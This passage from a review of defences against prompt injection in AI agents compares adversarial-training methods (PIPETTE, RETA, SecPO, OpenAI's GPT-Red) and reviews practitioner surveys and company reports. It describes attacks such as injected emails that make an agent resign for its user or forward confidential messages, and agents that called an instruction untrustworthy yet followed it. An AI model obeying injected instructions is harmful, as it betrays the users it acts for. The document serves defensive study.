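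On Qwen3-4B, one set of fixed injections succeeded on 46.2% of tasks before training and 3.6% after reinforcement learning with only the overall reward. Adding the written checks reduced this to 2.4%, and adding token scores reduced it to 1.4%. The model completed 61.9% of clean tasks before training, 59.8% after training with the overall reward alone and 65.0% after training with the full method. The full method's improvement over the original model amounts to three of the 97 clean tasks, so the safest reading is that it did not reduce performance on them.

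He and colleagues ran the final test of the full method against adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and two larger models, but not on Qwen3-4B. The first two columns of results give attack success rates within about 250 attempts, before and after PIPETTE.

| Model | TAP | Genetic search | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 → 0.0 | 17.5 → 2.5 | 40.2 → 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0 → 2.5 | 70.0 → 5.0 | 93.8 → 92.8 |
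| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0 → 5.0 | 92.5 → 10.0 | 50.5 → 49.5 |

The remaining rates of 0 to 10% are low, but 40 tasks are too few to show that they are close to zero. With a true rate of 7%, an attacker would still fail on all 40 about one time in twenty. A small language model wrote the injections, and a stronger one might find more. PIPETTE collects its injections by attacking the original agent and trains on them once. It doesn't attack the hardened agent, so it can miss weaknesses that appear only after training.

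### Does training on more strategies help?

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the same group (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of variety in RETA, a closely related method. RETA uses a similar list of strategies and the same two written checks, but no token scores. In a pilot, the group added RL-Hammer's injections to ordinary supervised training on Qwen3-4B. This made the agent slightly weaker against an unseen family of fixed injections, which succeeded on 30.7% of tasks, up from 25.7% for the original model.

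They then trained fresh agents on injections from successive stages of RL-Hammer's search. When the search had no reward for variety, an unseen attack's success rate rose from 20% against agents trained on the first stage to 25% against those trained on the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trend supports the idea, but the two last-stage rates differ by only five points.

After full training, six adaptive attacks succeeded on an average of 2.92% of tasks against Qwen3-4B and 3.75% against Llama-3.1-8B. Genetic search, the strongest of the six, succeeded on 7.5% and 5.0%, respectively. The test used 40 AgentDojo tasks for each model, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable on them. This selection makes the test harder, but it also means the rates don't describe AgentDojo as a whole.

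On clean tasks, RETA's completion rate fell from 61.9% to 60.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 48.5% to 45.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues found that the agent sometimes rejected harmless information it needed. In some successful attacks, it correctly wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but still carried it out, so a developer can't treat the written checks as proof of safe behaviour.

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of strategies more directly. They used language models to build simulated software environments, such as a hotel booking system, with 60 for training and 28 for testing. The injection strategies came from six fixed templates. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on three of the strategies and another on all six, then tested both on the three strategies left out of the first copy's training.

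| Training of Qwen3-8B | Attack success, % | User tasks completed under attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.19 | 65.57 |
| Same environments, no attacks | 28.75 | 71.98 |
| Three other strategies | 26.92 | 73.31 |
| All six strategies | 25.45 | 74.59 |

Most of the improvement came from practice in environments without attacks. Training on three attack strategies also gave some protection against unseen ones, but it lowered the attacks' success rate by only a further 1.8 points. Including the three test strategies in training lowered it by only another 1.5.

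Attack training mattered more on AgentDojo. Training without attacks reduced the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 29.2% to 27.1%, while training on all six strategies reduced it to 18.3%. Both success and completion rates include partial credit for partly finished tasks. The injections were fixed, so an attacker who revised them would probably do better. The completion rates in the table come from tasks under attack, so they don't show how the training affects ordinary use.

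### Attacking the current model during training

PIPETTE, RETA and ToolHazard all prepare their injections in advance. SecPO is closer to PGD training, because it searches for a new attack on the current version of the model at every training step. For each example, an attacker model proposes eight injections, the model being trained responds to them, and a judge model scores how far each response follows the injection. SecPO keeps the best and runs 30 rounds of this, for a total of 240 attempts per example. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs and also required commercial models as attacker and judge.

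Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. Their starting point was Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on fixed injections. It teaches the model to prefer a safe answer, which does the user's task, to an unsafe one, which follows the injection. Let g be the logarithm of the safe answer's probability divided by the unsafe answer's. The loss is

−log σ(β · [g(model) − g(reference)])

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The reference is the original model, included so that training doesn't change the model more than necessary. In Meta-SecAlign the reference reads the text with the injection, which is a problem because the original model is easily fooled. SecPO gives the reference the clean text instead.

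For example, suppose the model in training has g = 20, and the original model has g = −30 with the injection and g = 40 without it. Under the older loss, the bracket is 50 and σ gives 0.993, so the example has little further effect on training. Under SecPO, the bracket is −20 and σ gives 0.12, so the example still moves the model strongly towards the safe answer. The change matters most for examples where the injection had the greatest effect on the original model.

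The table separates the effect of the attack search from that of the new loss. It gives the share of 1,024 instruction-following examples on which a genetic search succeeded within 800 attempts.

| Model | Fixed injections, old loss | Searched injections, old loss | Searched injections, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |

Both changes helped. Chen and colleagues reused the injections they had found for Llama-3.1-8B on Qwen3.6-27B, which avoided a second search. The protection held against more than three times as many attack attempts as training had used. It also held against PISmith, an attack that works quite differently from the training search. PISmith succeeded on 7.0% of examples against the Llama model and 1.8% against the Qwen model.

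Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability hardly changed, from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen3.6-27B. The Qwen agent's completion rate on clean tasks also stayed within about a point of its previous level on two agent benchmarks.

The protection carried over to agent tasks, although the training examples contained none. With up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo tasks, the genetic search succeeded on 81.3% of tasks against the original Qwen3.6-27B, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. The agents in this test also received a repeat of the user's request as an extra safeguard. The median cost of a successful attack rose from $2.56 to $13.20, which may discourage some attackers but not one who expects to steal much more.

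The most surprising result is that SecPO training, which used only text, also stopped an adaptive attack that writes instructions onto images. The attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases against the original Qwen model, depending on the attack's goal, but never succeeded against the SecPO model, even with 1,600 attempts.

SecPO did less well against injections that presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. In a separate benchmark of 1,838 attacked agent tasks, 140 attacks succeeded, and in 75 of those the agent also finished the user's task. A user who checked only the finished work might not notice the attack.

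### Comparing the defences

The tests of these four methods differ too much to rank the methods by their headline rates, even though the rates are close. The table lists one result for each method, except SecPO, which has two.

| Method and model | Test | Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPETTE, Qwen3.6-27B | 40 AgentDojo tasks | genetic search, 248 attempts | 70.0 | 5.0 |
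| SecPO, Qwen3.6-27B | 80 AgentDojo tasks | genetic search, 800 attempts | 81.3 | 8.8 |
| SecPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 instruction examples | genetic search, 800 attempts | 100.0 | 12.3 |
| RETA, Qwen3-4B | 40 vulnerable AgentDojo tasks | genetic search | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| ToolHazard, Qwen3-8B | 28 simulated environments | three unseen fixed strategies | 37.2 | 26.9 |

PIPETTE and SecPO come closest to a direct comparison, since both used Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo and a genetic search. But SecPO faced three times as many attempts and a much stronger attacker model, so its higher failure rate doesn't mean that it protects less. The choice of test can greatly change the result. Without any defence, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 17.5% of tasks under PIPETTE's genetic search and on 100% of examples under SecPO's. Even without attacks, the same original Llama model completed 48.5% of AgentDojo's tasks in the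 RETA experiments and 40.2% in the PIPETTE experiments. A developer choosing between these methods would have to test them on the same agent and tasks, with as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

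## Reports from practice: surveys of practitioners and accounts by developers

Researchers ran nearly all the experiments described so far and could choose the attack, the budget and the test. There is much less evidence about what organisations do with real products. It comes mainly from surveys and interviews, which rarely cover adversarial training specifically, and from companies' accounts of their own work.

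### What surveys show about preparedness

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about how they secure machine-learning systems. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. Most built their models with standard toolkits, and only two built systems from scratch. Ten relied on machine learning sold as a service by companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A customer who rents a finished model this way may be unable to retrain it, in which case the supplier decides which attacks to train against.

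Most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders in that study lacked the skills to secure these systems, according to the summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). The paper also summarizes Boenisch and colleagues' interviews with 72 participants, who had low awareness of security and privacy threats because their work put functionality first.

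These findings concern machine-learning security in general and don't show how many organisations considered adversarial training, or how many tried it and gave it up because clean accuracy fell. An engineer's unfamiliarity with adversarial examples isn't evidence that they rejected the defence. The 2026 study, which also included interviews with people in industry, tests similarly broad hypotheses, including that a person's background influences their concern about attacks and that time, money and ethics affect whether organisations adopt security practices.

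In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why defences are missing. Earlier work had mostly blamed a lack of knowledge, so they used semi-structured interviews, which cover prepared topics but allow follow-up questions. The title suggests one reason: people who train models may see attacks as somebody else's job. That would be a particular problem for adversarial training, because choosing a perturbation set takes knowledge of attackers, running the training takes knowledge of models, and different teams may hold the two.

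All of these samples are selective. Kumar and colleagues included only organisations with fairly mature machine learning, and acknowledge that their sample had no start-ups and many security-sensitive participants. Such organisations are probably better prepared than most, so the shortage of skills may be worse elsewhere. The sample is also so small that, even if it had been random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

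Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). A sample of that size reduces random error but not selection bias, because people interested in security are more likely to answer a survey about it. Respondents can also report only the attacks that somebody noticed. Grosse and colleagues thank the MLOps community, a network of people who run machine-learning systems, for supporting a later study, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). If some participants came from that network, they may have known more about deployment than a typical developer.

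### The dispute over realistic attackers

In 2022, Apruzzese and five colleagues wrote a position paper titled "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's team had been unable to identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. If that is right, much of the research on adversarial training prepares models for attackers who may not exist.

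*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect intruders in network traffic. To compute gradients, an attacker needs the model's weights, which the owner of a deployed system keeps private. Outsiders can't normally query these systems either, and the features depend on one another. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field.

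The opposing view is that defenders must prepare for attackers who improve. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argued in 2018 that defences must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. It supported this by breaking seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, some of which had only blocked gradient-based searches.

An attacker without gradients can also search by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, measures the effect and keeps the best candidate at each step. This takes more trials than an attack that uses gradients to find the bytes that matter most, so the number of trials a system allows becomes part of the attack budget.

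The two sides are partly answering different questions. Apruzzese and colleagues' observation concerns how attackers find a change, not which changes they can make. In adversarial training, the defender uses gradients to find weak points, and an attacker who reaches the same altered input by luck does the same damage. But if real attackers make quite different changes, training on small gradient-based ones may not protect against any of them, and the malware experiments described earlier included cases close to this. The observation is therefore a better argument against copying a budget of 8/255 from image research than against adversarial training itself.

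The lack of documented cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. A victim sees the altered file but not the calculation that produced it, and may never notice a successful evasion. Still, a company with a limited security budget has good reason to deal first with the simple attacks it does see.

For AI agents, the claim that attackers lack access is much less convincing, because anyone can try prompts on a public product. Attackers don't need gradients either, since the genetic searches described earlier worked without them. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. This fits Apruzzese and colleagues' account of how attackers work, but it doesn't make the attacks less serious.

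OpenAI's chief information security officer has written that adversaries will spend significant time and resources on misleading ChatGPT's agent. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, quoted the statement and said this is why he doesn't consider guardrails a credible solution. He thinks stopping 99% of attacks is not good enough in security, because a motivated attacker will find one that still works.

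### Hardening OpenAI's browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains this agent on attacks written by another language model. The attacker model learns by reinforcement learning, and each attack develops in a loop:

1. The attacker proposes an injection, such as an email containing hidden instructions.
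2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's actions and its full reasoning.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. The company's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it has access to the agent's full reasoning, which users can't see. One way to deal with an unknown threat model is to train against an attacker that, like this one, has better access than a real attacker is likely to have.

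In the published example, the attacker sends the user an email with instructions to write a resignation letter. When the user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, follows the instructions and resigns on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that some strategies had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

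A newly discovered class of attacks prompted the December 2025 update, which gave all Atlas users an adversarially trained model and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI describes the process as continuous but gives no schedule. It also plans to imitate techniques it observes in real attacks and use them in the same process. The defender in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* works similarly, except that OpenAI tries to find new attacks before anyone uses them.

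The post gives no attack success rate before or after the update. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably decreased. The updated agent detected the injection in the company's demonstration, but OpenAI had already used that attack to improve its defences. Because the model and the safeguards changed together, outsiders can't tell how much adversarial training contributed.

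### Training against GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, that OpenAI trained at the same time as a varied group of defender models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI compares the computing power used to that of some of its largest post-training runs but doesn't give a number.

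The developer still has to describe the attacker. Each training scenario specifies what counts as success and which part of the agent's surroundings GPT-Red controls, such as an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. An attack through a route that no scenario includes would be an unforeseen attack in the sense used for images.

OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.3. The finished GPT-Red still broke nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. This may be the post's most useful result for judging adversarial training, because models trained against one attacker remained vulnerable to a stronger one from the same company.

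OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in scenarios held out from training. OpenAI calls an injection direct when it comes from a user who tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect injections, which arrive in material the agent reads, matter most for a browser agent.

GPT-5.6 Sol had already faced the attacker, GPT-Red, though not in these scenarios. OpenAI had finished training GPT-Red before using it on GPT-5.6, so the result doesn't show what an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself could do. PIPETTE's results leave a similar question open. An average can also hide weakness to one kind of attack. "Fake Chain-of-Thought", a class of direct attack, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and its success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol is still given only as "below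 10%".

OpenAI also reports that this training left the model's normal abilities unaffected and that the improvement didn't come from refusing legitimate requests. It keeps GPT-Red private because the model would be useful to criminals, so outside researchers can't repeat the test with the same attacker.

Two other experiments show how strong an automated attacker can be. In a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, practising on a simulated version before using its attacks on the real agent. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red didn't need the real agent's weights, but OpenAI gave it a simulation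 that closely matched the real system, and an outsider would have to build one.

### Results for the GPT-6 models

OpenAI continued this training for its next generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives results from tests by the company and by Gray Swan, an outside AI testing firm. The table converts OpenAI's robustness scores into attack success rates. The card doesn't name the older model in the indirect test, but that model's result matches the 3.77% that TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported for GPT-5.6 Sol.

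| Test of indirect injections | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-Red tests | average per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's 1,810 selected attacks | at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The success rate fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's test and by a factor of about three in Gray Swan's. Part of the difference comes from what each rate counts. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 3.77% per attempt would give a 44% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and a rate of 0.21% would give a 3.1% chance. Gray Swan's figure is well below 44% for the older model and well above 3.1% for Astra.

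The most likely explanation is that training on GPT-Red's attacks protects best against similar attacks. The comparison can't prove this, because the two tests use different scenarios, repeated attempts aren't independent, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. A developer choosing a model would still do better to rely on the 8.5% figure, because it comes from attacks collected outside the company and accounts for attackers who try more than once.

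OpenAI took more care to include new attackers when it tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give harmful help. A model whose attacks were not used in training wrote half of the prompts in the fixed set. In a second test, unfamiliar attackers adjusted their approach over several messages, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI describes Astra's improvement over earlier models as promising evidence that its robustness generalises.

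However, the fixed prompts make the progress between generations look greater than it is. Attacker models generated them to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that the scores don't represent performance on real traffic. It also repeats jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. This is a sensible check, because updates often weakened older protection in the image and malware experiments.

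Scores from different years are hard to compare. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, and its attackers keep changing. New models also arrive so quickly that an independent test can be out of date within weeks. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update that includes a section on prompt injection, on 7 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

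### Anthropic and Google

Google describes the same problem in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), and Anthropic does so in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. Anthropic's account concerns Claude, which can also work as a browser agent. It gives the example of an email that looks like a supplier's inquiry but contains instructions in white text on a white background. The user can't see the instructions, but the agent reads them and forwards confidential messages before drafting the replies the user wanted.

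Anthropic explains that browsing increases the risk of prompt injection because an injection can sit in any page, document, advertisement or script the agent loads. A developer can't list all of these in advance. The company describes Claude Opus 4.5 as a major improvement over earlier models, in both the model and the safeguards around it, but considers prompt injection far from solved. As with Atlas, we can't tell from an improvement in the whole product how much training contributed.

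### From a test rate to a rate of real attacks

A company's attack success rate measures how often attempted attacks work. The number that succeed in use also depends on how many injections the agent encounters. Suppose an agent reads ten million pages a day and follows 0.21% of the injections it encounters. If one page in 100,000 contains an injection, the agent encounters 100 a day and follows about one every five days. If one page in 1,000 contains one, it follows about 21 a day.

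None of these accounts includes the number of injections the products receive, which can change. Attackers may give up on a product that is hard to fool, or concentrate on one that handles a lot of money. They will also tend to reuse whatever works, so their success rate may be higher than the average over a company's test set. But the attackers OpenAI uses in its tests have computing power and inside information that most criminals lack, so real attacks could be less successful than those in the tests.

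Companies also choose which results to publish, and a business selling an agent has a reason to emphasise improvement, though its figures may still be accurate. OpenAI did publish the vending-machine failure and Gray Swan's less favourable result, and it expects that prompt injection, like fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

OpenAI therefore also tries to limit what a successful attack can do. It advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, to give it narrow tasks, and to check before approving a purchase or message. These precautions don't require anyone to predict the attack. In the company's simulated workplace tests, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to ask for approval reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, without retraining. Those tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to cause mistakes, so they don't show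 how well the policy would work against someone trying to get around it.
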